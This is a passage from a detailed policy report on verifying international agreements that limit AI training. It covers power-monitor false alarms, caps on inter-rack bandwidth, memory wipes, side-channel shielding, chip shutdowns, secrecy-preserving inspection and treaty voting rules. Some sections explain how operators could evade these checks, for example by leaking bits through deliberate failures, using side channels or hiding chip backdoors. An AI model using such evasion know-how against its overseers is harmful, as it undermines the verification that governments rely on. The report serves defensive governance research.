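| An alarm in one hour | About 1,070 an hour |
| Alarms in two hours running | About 115 an hour |
| Alarms in three hours running | About 12 an hour |
| Alarms in six hours running | One every two to three days |

Inspectors could handle twelve reports an hour if they used them to decide which records to rerun. A trusted facility that can rerun 10,000 records a month could check about 14 an hour.

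A large training run would also trigger alarms on many chips at once. The site's hourly total of false alarms would normally vary by only about 34 in either direction, so a thousand extra alarms from secret training would stand out.

All these calculations assume that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful. A software update could change the current of every chip in the building at once, and a customer's unusual program could trigger the same chip for hours. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes a similar problem in using power grid measurements to find unreported computing. The researchers set a standard test to raise a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, but it raised a hundred to a thousand times as many because the background noise changed from hour to hour. They propose setting a different alarm level for each hour of the day and combining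 evidence over several hours, but they have not tested either idea and would need a year of data from each meter to do it. Demand for inference also rises and falls during the day, so Kimpson's monitor would need similar tests in a working data centre.

One meter for the whole building would avoid the problem of 10,000 separate alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a 2026 detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's total power use. Its developers tested it on simulated power data, in which one main job ran alongside several smaller ones, not on measurements from a real building.

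### Limiting what the chips can send

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights during training, whereas groups of chips running inference mostly need to receive questions and send answers. An agreement could therefore require operators to remove the fast cables between racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) and leave only slow connections.

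*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives the speed of the fast cables as about 400 gigabytes per second and suggests limiting each rack of about 100 H100-equivalents to 100 kilobytes per second. The limit is based on Google's reported traffic in late 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 kilobytes of incoming text per rack per second. If a model has a trillion weights and an update takes one byte per weight, sending the update would take 2.5 seconds over the fast cables and almost four months at the limit. A training run needs thousands of updates.

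Unlike compute accounting, this doesn't depend on knowing how heavily the chips are used or on the owner keeping complete records, because a group of chips that can't exchange data fast enough can't take part in a large run. The equipment is also simple, and according to the post, governments could install it securely with a year's notice.

The slowdown would be smaller than the example suggests, because developers already have training methods that exchange far less data, and they may improve these methods once they have a reason to. A limit on data transfer between racks also wouldn't restrict training inside a single rack. At 40% utilisation, a rack of 100 H100-equivalents would take more than nine months to perform 10^24 FLOP, but it could run small research experiments every day.

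The limit would also affect honest customers. It is more than enough for text but far too low for video, so services that generate or analyse video would need faster connections and closer monitoring.

### Wiping the memory

A secret training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere. If inspectors regularly had the whole memory overwritten, the operator would have to send the model back through the slow connection each time.

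The operator must prove that everything previously in the machines' memory has been erased. An inspector's computer sends a short starting number, from which the data centre's machines calculate enough new numbers to fill their memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places in memory and allows too little time to recalculate them. Correct answers show that the memory was full of these numbers, leaving no room for anything else. Afterwards, the operator reloads the permitted model from an approved copy over a fast connection.

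samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. On a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. Larger machines are harder to wipe quickly because the numbers written to memory must be slow to recalculate. In one calculation, a machine that had to work out about 2,000 numbers for every one it kept would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Amodo shortened this by dividing the memory into sections and filling them at the same time.

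| Part of a GB200 tray (one shelf of a recent Nvidia rack) | Estimated time to wipe |
|---|---|
| Working memory only | 43 minutes |
| Disks as well | More than 24 hours |

Amodo scaled up both estimates from tests on smaller equipment and has not timed a wipe of a full tray. The disk estimate is based on a single one-terabyte drive, which started at its advertised speed but slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A tray has about 15 terabytes. Writing to several disks at once or keeping the disks outside the monitored racks might help. Cankaya likewise expects a wipe to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

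A 43-minute wipe once a day would use 3% of the operator's computing time. That may be acceptable, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls for wipes every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, about 3 gigabytes could get through in the eight hours between wipes, enough for a small model, compared with 30 megabytes in five minutes. Wiping every eight hours would take 9% of the computing time, and wiping every five minutes is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes.

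The wipe also has to be almost complete. A one-gigabyte model takes up 0.005% of the memory in a rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each. Amodo hopes to leave less than about one gigabyte unwiped. Ordinary software cannot reach some of the memory, and network switches have their own memory, which samdorey has not yet worked out how to wipe. All the connected machines must be wiped at the same moment, or the operator could move data from one to another.

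### Shielding against unmonitored communication

A limit on network cables works only if data can't travel another way. Electronic equipment can send signals through the air, its power cables and even its cooling pipes, and a determined state might hide extra hardware to use these routes.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes reducing data leaks to a few kilobits per second, which is far cheaper than stopping them completely. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The paper suggests weakening stray signals with metal enclosures around groups of racks and with filters on their cables, masking the rest with artificial noise, and using sensors and surprise inspections to look for hidden transmitters.

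MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards, inspectors and the most thorough check, which is to take racks apart to look for hidden components. At $4 million a rack, dismantling ten could destroy $40 million of equipment. MIRI based its estimate on three weeks of reading published research, and expects that governments would want to build a prototype and attack it before they relied on the design.

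### Controls inside the chip

Chipmakers could build some of these functions into the chips, so that inspectors wouldn't need a coil on every cable. Besides logging its own work, as in Shavit's scheme, a chip could block data exchange with more than a set number of other chips, or stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Some designs place a second processor beside the AI chip, in a case that would show any tampering, to check each job before it runs.

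Today's AI chips can't do this reliably. Their counters measure activity and power use, but an owner with full control of the machine can falsify the readings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such checks need tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring software, which do not yet exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems. Another is the variety of chips and networks, because a control designed for one system may not work on another.

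On-chip controls suit a later stage of an agreement better than its first year, because manufacturers would first have to design and sell new chips that rival governments trust.

### Switching the chips off

If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the parties can agree to switch them off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, because a chip without power can't compute. Inspectors could watch the operator disconnect the servers, seal the switches, and leave cameras and a power meter in place. They could also count the chips repeatedly by serial number to check whether anyone had taken some to use elsewhere.

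A power meter is far more conclusive at a site that is supposed to be shut down than at a working one. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 drew about 63 watts when it was on but idle, so 10,000 of them would draw 630 kW before doing any work. At the lowest energy use per operation they measured, 10^24 operations would take at least 16 kW for a year. Lights and security systems in a large building could use that much, so the servers would need a separate meter. Newer chips need less energy, so the alarm level would have to be lower for them.

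A shutdown is also quick to reverse. A site with 100,000 H100s could restart and perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. The seals and meter would have to alert inspectors immediately, and governments would have to decide in advance how to respond, since they would have little time to negotiate.

Operators might need to switch off only part of a site. In the accounting example, the declared work would have needed only 7,500 of the 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Disconnecting the other 2,500 would remove most of the room for hidden training, but it would leave the operator without spare chips for busy hours.

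A full shutdown is expensive. A site with 100,000 H100s has roughly $5 billion of hardware. If that hardware lasts five years, each idle year wastes about $1 billion of it, or $2.7 million a day. The operator would save on electricity but lose its income from the site, and its customers would lose the services that run there, including those unrelated to training.

Monitoring, if it worked, would cost much less than a shutdown. Cankaya's ideal budget for such a site is $50 million, which is how much value the equipment loses in 18 days of shutdown. Operators would therefore have a strong reason to help develop monitoring before any agreement began. If governments ordered a shutdown first and the tools then took one to two years to prepare, the idle equipment at this site alone would lose $1–2 billion in value.

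## How could firms and governments keep their secrets under inspection?

Checks on a working data centre can reveal much more than whether its owner is keeping an agreement. A firm might lose trade secrets to a competitor, and a government might show a rival how its armed forces use AI. Either could refuse inspections for that reason, even if it did not intend to cheat.

### What could inspectors learn?

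The first five secrets in the table belong mostly to firms and their customers, and the last three mostly to governments.

| Secret | Who would want it | Checks that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival developers, foreign states | Reruns of declared work |
| Training methods | Rival developers, foreign states | Reruns of training, recorders on cables between servers, interviews with staff |
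| Training data | Rival developers, copyright holders | Reruns of training |
| Customers' messages | Police, spies, the customers' competitors | Stored network traffic, reruns of inference |
| Chip and server designs | Other chipmakers, hackers | Dismantling racks to look for hidden parts |
| Military and intelligence work | Rival states | Work logs, cloud bills, power readings |
| Locations of sites | Military planners | Declarations, chip registers, location checks |
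| Weak points in power, cooling or security | Military planners, saboteurs | Site visits, power meters |

Small secrets are the hardest to protect. Someone who wants to steal a large model's weights needs a disk or a fast connection, but a new training method may fit on one page, and an inspector who saw it could remember it.

Governments should expect some inspectors to be spies. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, which both sides quietly accepted.

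Site locations are a separate problem because inspectors need to know them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have to be confident that the other had declared all its relevant computing sites. Each would then have a list of the other's sites to target in a future war. Vaynman describes the same problem with military bases, and sees no solution when inspectors and military planners need the same information. Declaring the largest AI sites would reveal little, because satellites can already find them, but a list that included small military sites would reveal much more.

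### When is no level of openness acceptable?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains in five steps how two states can fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer.

1. An arms race is expensive, so both states would gain from an agreement to avoid it.
2. A state will keep the agreement only if the other is likely enough to detect cheating. This sets a minimum level of openness.
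3. Openness also reveals information that would help the other state in a war or an arms race.
4. If it reveals too much, the other state gains more by using that information than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum level of openness.
5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

They express the second step as a condition, which in simplified form is:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × value of the agreement ≥ p × gain from success − cost of trying

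Here p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that inspectors detect one that has not yet succeeded. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, because the agreement ends if inspectors detect the programme or if it succeeds and the other state sees the result. Suppose p is 10%, success is worth 50, trying costs 1 and the agreement is worth 5. Then d must be at least 78% to deter cheating. If the visits that the host can safely allow give only a 60% chance of detection, the two states cannot make an agreement.

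Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could therefore never reassure other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

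Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners can block agreements only because neither side can safely accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman's cases are good evidence that fear of espionage mattered, but it is harder to show that this fear decided each outcome.

The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where inspectors have to look closely at a building that holds other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material at a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs they might have to search many military bases. By the same reasoning, a data centre is fairly safe to inspect if it has only commercial customers, but not if it also processes intelligence data.

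Coe and Vaynman's theory also gives a reason to develop checks that protect secrets. If inspections gave the other side no military advantage, the two states in their model could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and real ones would, so even a check that leaked no secrets would not guarantee an agreement.

### Does better analysis help inspectors or spies?

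Daley argues that software that can spot a banned training run in inspection data can also find secrets there. A series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, news of hiring and scientific papers. They could also store the reports and search them again later with better software.

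Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A state that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the first state is complying. Hardliners in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more fearful.

Much of this argument does not apply to designs that release only a yes or a no. Each answer contains at most one bit of information, and no software can extract more than that. If inspectors received 10,000 answers a month, they would get at most 1.25 kilobytes. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 60 million years.

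A short secret is less safe, because something like a 256-bit encryption key could fit into one day's answers. The owner knows which answers should be yes and would notice a false one, so a dishonest machine can't choose its answers freely to leak the key. But Cankaya points out that a machine could fail on purpose, and counts one bit of leaked information for each failure. The choice of which rerun fails can carry more. If the two sides tolerated ten failures in 10,000 reruns a month, the pattern of failures could carry about 110 bits a month, and the key would leak in less than three months. The parties would therefore have to agree on a maximum number of failures and investigate if the machines exceeded it.

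Sometimes an agreement requires states to disclose the very thing they want to keep secret. In Daley's example agreement, states must declare a large training run before it starts, so rivals learn that a major new model is on the way. No verification design can hide this, because the agreement is meant to give such warnings.

Daley's claim is therefore strongest for continuous data, such as power readings and work logs, and weakest for single answers to fixed questions. He recommends testing how much each check reveals beyond the answer, including after many repeated questions. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but not yet in a whole system facing a hostile state.

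### How chemical plants protect their secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this conflict through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover or remove things it wants to keep secret, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that these things have nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The table adapts the convention's main measures to a data centre.

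| Measure in the convention | Possible equivalent in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove confidential papers and cover sensitive equipment | Cover other customers' servers but leave the serial numbers visible |
| Log off computers and turn off displays | Blank the operators' screens |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Rerun work only to answer an agreed question |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings at random | Let inspectors choose some of the racks at random |
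| Admit only certain inspectors to the most sensitive areas | Admit one inspector to a military customer's room |

Managed access would work well for counting chips, since inspectors can read serial numbers and follow cables without seeing any data. It would be much less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. At a chemical plant, inspectors may be able to rule out a weapon by glancing under a cover, but an AI chip looks the same whatever it is computing.

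The convention's timetable would also be a problem. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Within the first 12 hours, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves, which would make it harder to remove chips but not to delete files. An AI agreement could safely allow such a delay only if the inspectors already held commitments to the site's records.

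### A machine that both sides have to trust

Nuclear inspectors face a problem similar to an AI auditor's. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, they want to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers. In the simplest kind, a detector and a computer sit in a closed box that shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

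According to *Information barriers and authentication*, the box must not release classified information, and the inspectors must have good reason to believe that the light matches the measurement. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call the host's check "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication". In their account, the box takes the place of a third party that both sides trust.

It is difficult to build a device that both sides can trust. If the host builds the box, a hidden switch could turn the light green whatever the measurement shows. If the inspectors build it, it could secretly store the measurement. The inspectors can't take the box home to examine it once it has handled classified data. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* adds that all but the simplest measurements need complex electronics, which make it harder to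 check for either kind of tampering. Cankaya concludes that in three decades of research nobody has built electronics that both sides could trust, except for extremely simple chips.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspectors supply its program. Each side would also bring its own device for reading the result.

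Another approach avoids recording the secret. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes a test in which scientists beam neutrons through a warhead and count those that reach the detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the count a real warhead would produce. If a real warhead would add 3,000 at one detector and 6,000 at another, the host loads 7,000 and 4,000. Both totals then come to about 10,000, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake warhead would give uneven totals.

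A dishonest host might load the detectors with counts that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the scientists also test a reference warhead, and the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use with which warhead. If the host has prepared one set of detectors for a fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of exposing the deception in each test and a 99.9% chance over ten tests.

The inspectors still have to trust equipment they are not allowed to examine. Marleau, discussing a similar method in R&D World, says the host would have to load the detector and carry out the whole measurement. Inspectors find it harder to believe a result when they control less of the process.

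The sealed facility in Cankaya's design is an information barrier for a data centre. Its job is harder than that of a barrier for warhead inspections, because a warhead detector produces a fairly short list of counts, whereas rerunning AI work takes fast, complex chips that nobody can fully check. Cankaya would therefore compare results from at least three sets of machines: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. An answer leaves the facility only if all the sets agree.

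Each side could also pair a fast chip it does not trust with a simple device it does. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the result the owner declared, then compares that result with the chip's output. A corrupted chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the declared result.

### What does each method still reveal?

None of the technical methods hides everything, and they leak different kinds of information.

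| Method | What inspectors receive | What it may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to network traffic | Fingerprints | How busy the site is, and when |
| Sealed facility | An agreed verdict | A few bits through failures or timing, or far more if someone defeats its protections |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof and a public claim | Usually the model's architecture |
| Secure areas inside chips | A signed statement of which program ran | Potentially everything, to someone with the right keys |
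| Low-resolution sensors | Power or current readings | The type of work, and when activity rises or falls |

With commitments, the number of fingerprints can reveal how busy a site is. If each fingerprint covers a fixed amount of data, twice as many arrive when traffic doubles. Having each one cover a second of traffic would avoid this, because they would arrive at a constant rate. Cankaya has not settled how much traffic each fingerprint should cover. Inspectors could also guess a short message and check whether its fingerprint matches, so the parties would have to mix random data into each record before fingerprinting it.

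The sealed facility needs much stronger protection than the rest of the data centre because the inspectors' machines handle the owner's secrets there. A leak of a few kilobits per second may be tolerable elsewhere, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter inside the facility. The owner's equipment would receive each answer and resend it at a different moment, to block signals in the timing or the light. The facility might be as small as three racks, which makes careful guarding more practical.

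*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that the checker of a zero-knowledge proof still learns whatever the claim itself reveals. Cankaya notes that standard systems hide a model's weights but publish its architecture, including the number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret. A newer method reveals only the approximate size, but it works for a type of model used mainly with images.

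Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a faster alternative to full proofs. It gives up some secrecy because it shows the checker a few randomly chosen steps of the calculation.

Some AI chips already have secure areas where a program can process data without the machine's owner seeing it. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. This can work for organisations that trust the same chipmaker. *AViD Workshop 2026* cautions that the protection depends on how the manufacturer manages the encryption keys and is limited against someone who can physically attack the chip, both of which would concern rival states.

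The same report counts the low resolution of power sensors as an advantage where secrecy matters most. Missile inspectors have benefited from similarly coarse measurements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. American inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish an SS-20's three warheads from an SS-25's single warhead without learning how the warheads worked.

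Inspectors could average a data centre's power readings over an hour. That would hide many details of a developer's methods, but it would also hide the rapid changes that best distinguish training from inference. Vaynman adds that inspectors may have to explain how a sensor works to prove that it collects only the agreed data. This could also help the host work out how to fool it.

### Should military data centres be exempt?

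Governments would probably ask to exempt their military and intelligence sites, but these sites are becoming harder to separate from commercial AI. Help Net Security lists partnerships of the defence contractor Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. If commercial data centres also run military work, an exemption for that work could cover part of an otherwise ordinary building.

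Arms control has precedents for exemptions from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the US law implementing it lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security. Under nuclear safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount.

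An AI agreement could similarly cap the number of exempt chips, depending on the training threshold. A state could exempt a substantial military site under a high threshold, but hardly any chips under a low one. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 exempt H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but 80 could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover even military and intelligence work. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. One of their schemes would use special monitoring hardware and analyse private data in a data centre that both sides had checked. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI inside weapons.

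Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government could train its military models at a monitored data centre, then move the finished models to exempt machines whose connections are too slow for large training runs. The government would still have to trust the sealed facility with the training records.

Inspectors might also be able to stay outside a secret site. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. At a military data centre, inspectors could check that nobody brought in extra chips, and read a power meter at the boundary. Hourly readings might reveal preparations for an operation, so inspectors could instead take a monthly total,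 which would hide these preparations but still let them calculate the most computation the site could have done.

### Chips suspected of backdoors

China's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 shows that one country's safeguard can look like a security threat to another. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and switch them off remotely.

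Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to gain access or control. The regulator published no technical evidence of one and may have had a commercial motive, because doubts about the H20 could help Chinese chipmakers. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the American think tank CSIS asks whether the location checks in the Chip Security Act would preserve or erode foreign trust in American technology.

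Nvidia could hardly prove that its chip was safe. Even if it gave the regulator its designs, which are valuable secrets, the factory might have made something different. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious change by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits. The change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several checks during design and manufacture.

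Recorders on a data centre's cables would avoid part of the dispute, because China would not have to accept an American location feature inside the chips and the United States would not have to trust records from a Chinese one. The recorders could also make a backdoor less useful, because they would record any data a chip sent through those cables.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues would not reliably stop a hidden off-switch, because it leaves the content of users' requests unchanged, and someone could hide the command that triggers it in an ordinary question. A government that feared this would need to run its essential services on chips it trusted.

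### Customers' privacy and the law on searches

Audits of inference use messages from customers who are not party to the agreement. If auditors rerun 10,000 of a service's 100 million monthly replies inside the sealed facility, they process one in 10,000. But the owner has to store every customer's messages in case an auditor asks for them. A site that produces 17 terabytes of replies a day would accumulate about 6,200 terabytes in a year.

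Deleting messages after a few weeks would protect customers better, but Cankaya wants auditors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software. European law might not allow messages to be kept that long. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom for up to two years, even though those records left out what people had said. An AI agreement could set a short deadline for audits, after which the owner could delete the messages.

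Privacy also depends on what the agreement bans. Auditors can measure computation without interpreting messages, but enforcing a ban on certain uses of AI would require someone or something to read them. Cankaya suggests using AI programs as inspectors, including one design that can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* acknowledges that strictly enforcing rules on AI use could lead to mass surveillance, but argues that secure areas in chips could also protect privacy.

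Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large computing clusters and require several parties to approve any enforcement. For commercial services, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes letting users inspect each disclosure about their data, instead of relying only on limits on what the service can release. Customers of a monitored data centre could have the same right.

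National law also limits searches of private premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence against the business by showing that they chose it under a neutral plan. Under the US law on chemical weapons inspections, if the owner refuses, a routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection needs probable cause, meaning evidence that points to a violation at that site.

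Random audits of declared data centres could fit American law fairly easily. Challenge inspections would be harder if the suspicion came from a secret source. The accusing state might have to give its evidence to a judge in the country it suspected before inspectors could search an unwilling owner's building. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring owners to agree to inspections before operating a large cluster. Courts have allowed warrantless searches in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms dealing, but in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels the same way.

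China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Inspectors could work more easily under such rules if the data stayed on site and only a verdict left. The American chemical weapons law similarly forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad.

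## What would governments have to agree on, and how close are they?

Governments have to settle some questions that no instrument can answer for them. If an auditor finds that two reruns in a row don't match a data centre's records, governments need to have already agreed on who may inspect the site, how much proof establishes a breach, and what they will do next.

Three proposals take very different approaches to what governments would have to agree on. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is a full treaty text. The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues, published in July 2025, lays out options and leaves most of the choices to negotiators. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China.

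| Decision | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Make many kinds of agreement checkable | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services, with a joint technical body | Left open | Governments everywhere can follow AI research, because all of it is public |
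| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Left open, with licences for chips as one option | States risk losing their data centres |
| Other countries | Join, or lose access to AI chips | Depends on the agreement | Dozens of companies worldwide may catch up with the leaders |

### Who can order an inspection?

States can inspect each other or have an international body do it. Uppsala University (2026) compared past treaties and found that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other.

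MIRI's draft combines the two. A technical body collects declarations and passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own checks. Inspectors from both countries must be on site and approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Ten H100s could complete a run of that size in a month, so inspectors would have many runs to review. Either country could also delay the other's permitted work, although the technical body may exempt safe uses such as medical technology.

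Harack and colleagues describe less direct arrangements. An international body could check only whether each country has put the rules into its own law and enforces them, as happens in civil aviation. Or teams of experts from other states could assess each country, as they do for rules against money laundering. Host countries would probably prefer these arrangements because they protect secrets, while the states relying on the results would prefer to inspect directly.

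A treaty's voting rules matter a great deal when an alarm is ambiguous. The table compares MIRI's draft with the two main precedents.

| | Comprehensive test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Council of 51 states | Council of 41 states, without the accuser and the accused | The United States and China |
| Rule | 30 must vote in favour | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters vote against | Both must agree |
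| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours | No deadline |
| Use so far | None, as the treaty is not in force | No member has ever requested one | None |

If ten governments opposed an inspection, 20 supported it and the rest abstained, it would go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but fail under the test ban, where an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A request to inspect China based on the American accusation over the small seismic events of June 2020, which no other government had confirmed, would have struggled to get the 30 votes the test ban requires.

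MIRI says it modelled the challenge inspections in its draft agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the voting rule is much closer to the opposite of the convention's. Both council members must agree to an inspection, so either can veto one on its own territory. The council can admit more members, but each would also get a veto. The procedure could therefore work against other countries, but not against the two that matter most. Excluding the suspected state from the vote would solve this, but with only two members, the accuser would then decide alone. The main protection against harassment would then be the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

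Twenty visits a year would be enough only if analysts had already narrowed down the list of suspected sites. In the earlier search example, inspectors would need more than 15 years to visit the roughly 310 sites flagged by one check, but only about seven months to visit the 12 left after a second check.

The chemical weapons record also suggests that governments are reluctant to request challenge inspections, because a request is a public accusation and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Even after chemical attacks in Syria, governments relied on special investigations instead. By contrast, the United States and Russia regularly used their quota of 18 nuclear inspections a year under New START, where a visit implied no suspicion. An AI agreement might do better with a quota of visits that each side expects the other to use.

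### How much evidence is enough?

Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They ask how worried a state should be if a foolproof system covers 80% of a rival's computing hardware and misses the rest. They answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose, so governments have to make that judgment.

It also depends on what a government plans to do with the evidence. Acting makes sense when the probability of a violation is higher than:

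cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of ignoring a real violation)

The table uses invented harm scores. In the middle column, ignoring a real violation scores 100. In the last column it scores 10,000, as it might for a government that fears a violation could lead to human extinction.

| Response, and its cost if the state is innocent | Probability needed if a missed violation costs 100 | If it costs 10,000 |
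|---|---|---|
| Inspection (5) | 5% | 0.05% |
| Sanctions (50) | 33% | 0.5% |
| Military strike (900) | 90% | 8% |

An agreement could therefore require little evidence for a visit and a great deal for sanctions or force. But governments that accept the same facts may still disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. They would have to settle some of that disagreement in the treaty, before anyone suspects a violation.

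Negotiators have faced similar problems with other limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. Because nobody can predict an explosion's yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They still had a long dispute in the 1980s, when the United States used uncertain seismic estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of likely violations.

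MIRI's draft is stricter, with a presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent, but a developer who exceeded the limit by 1% through a miscalculation would fall under the same presumption as a secret military project. A small tolerance, with a duty to report overshoots, would distinguish the two cases.

The parties also need to agree on what they are measuring. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calls definitions and mechanics annoying but critical. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model's attempts at a task are inference, but the developer uses them to adjust its weights. MIRI's draft defines reinforcement learning as training, while Dean and Larsen's scheme for company reports lists the attempts under internal inference. If the attempts took 80% of the computation, a developer who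 counted only the weight adjustments could do five times as much work under the same limit as one who counted both.

### What would follow a breach?

Under MIRI's draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Even with no delay in the council, the process could take about a week, while a site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

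Governments could deal with this by switching off the suspect machines while inspectors investigate. The draft already requires owners to power off any AI hardware that the technical body can't verify. At the depreciation rate calculated earlier, a week's shutdown would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $19 million, plus lost business. If the accusation were mistaken, the shutdown would do modest harm, much less than sanctions or a military strike.

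If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

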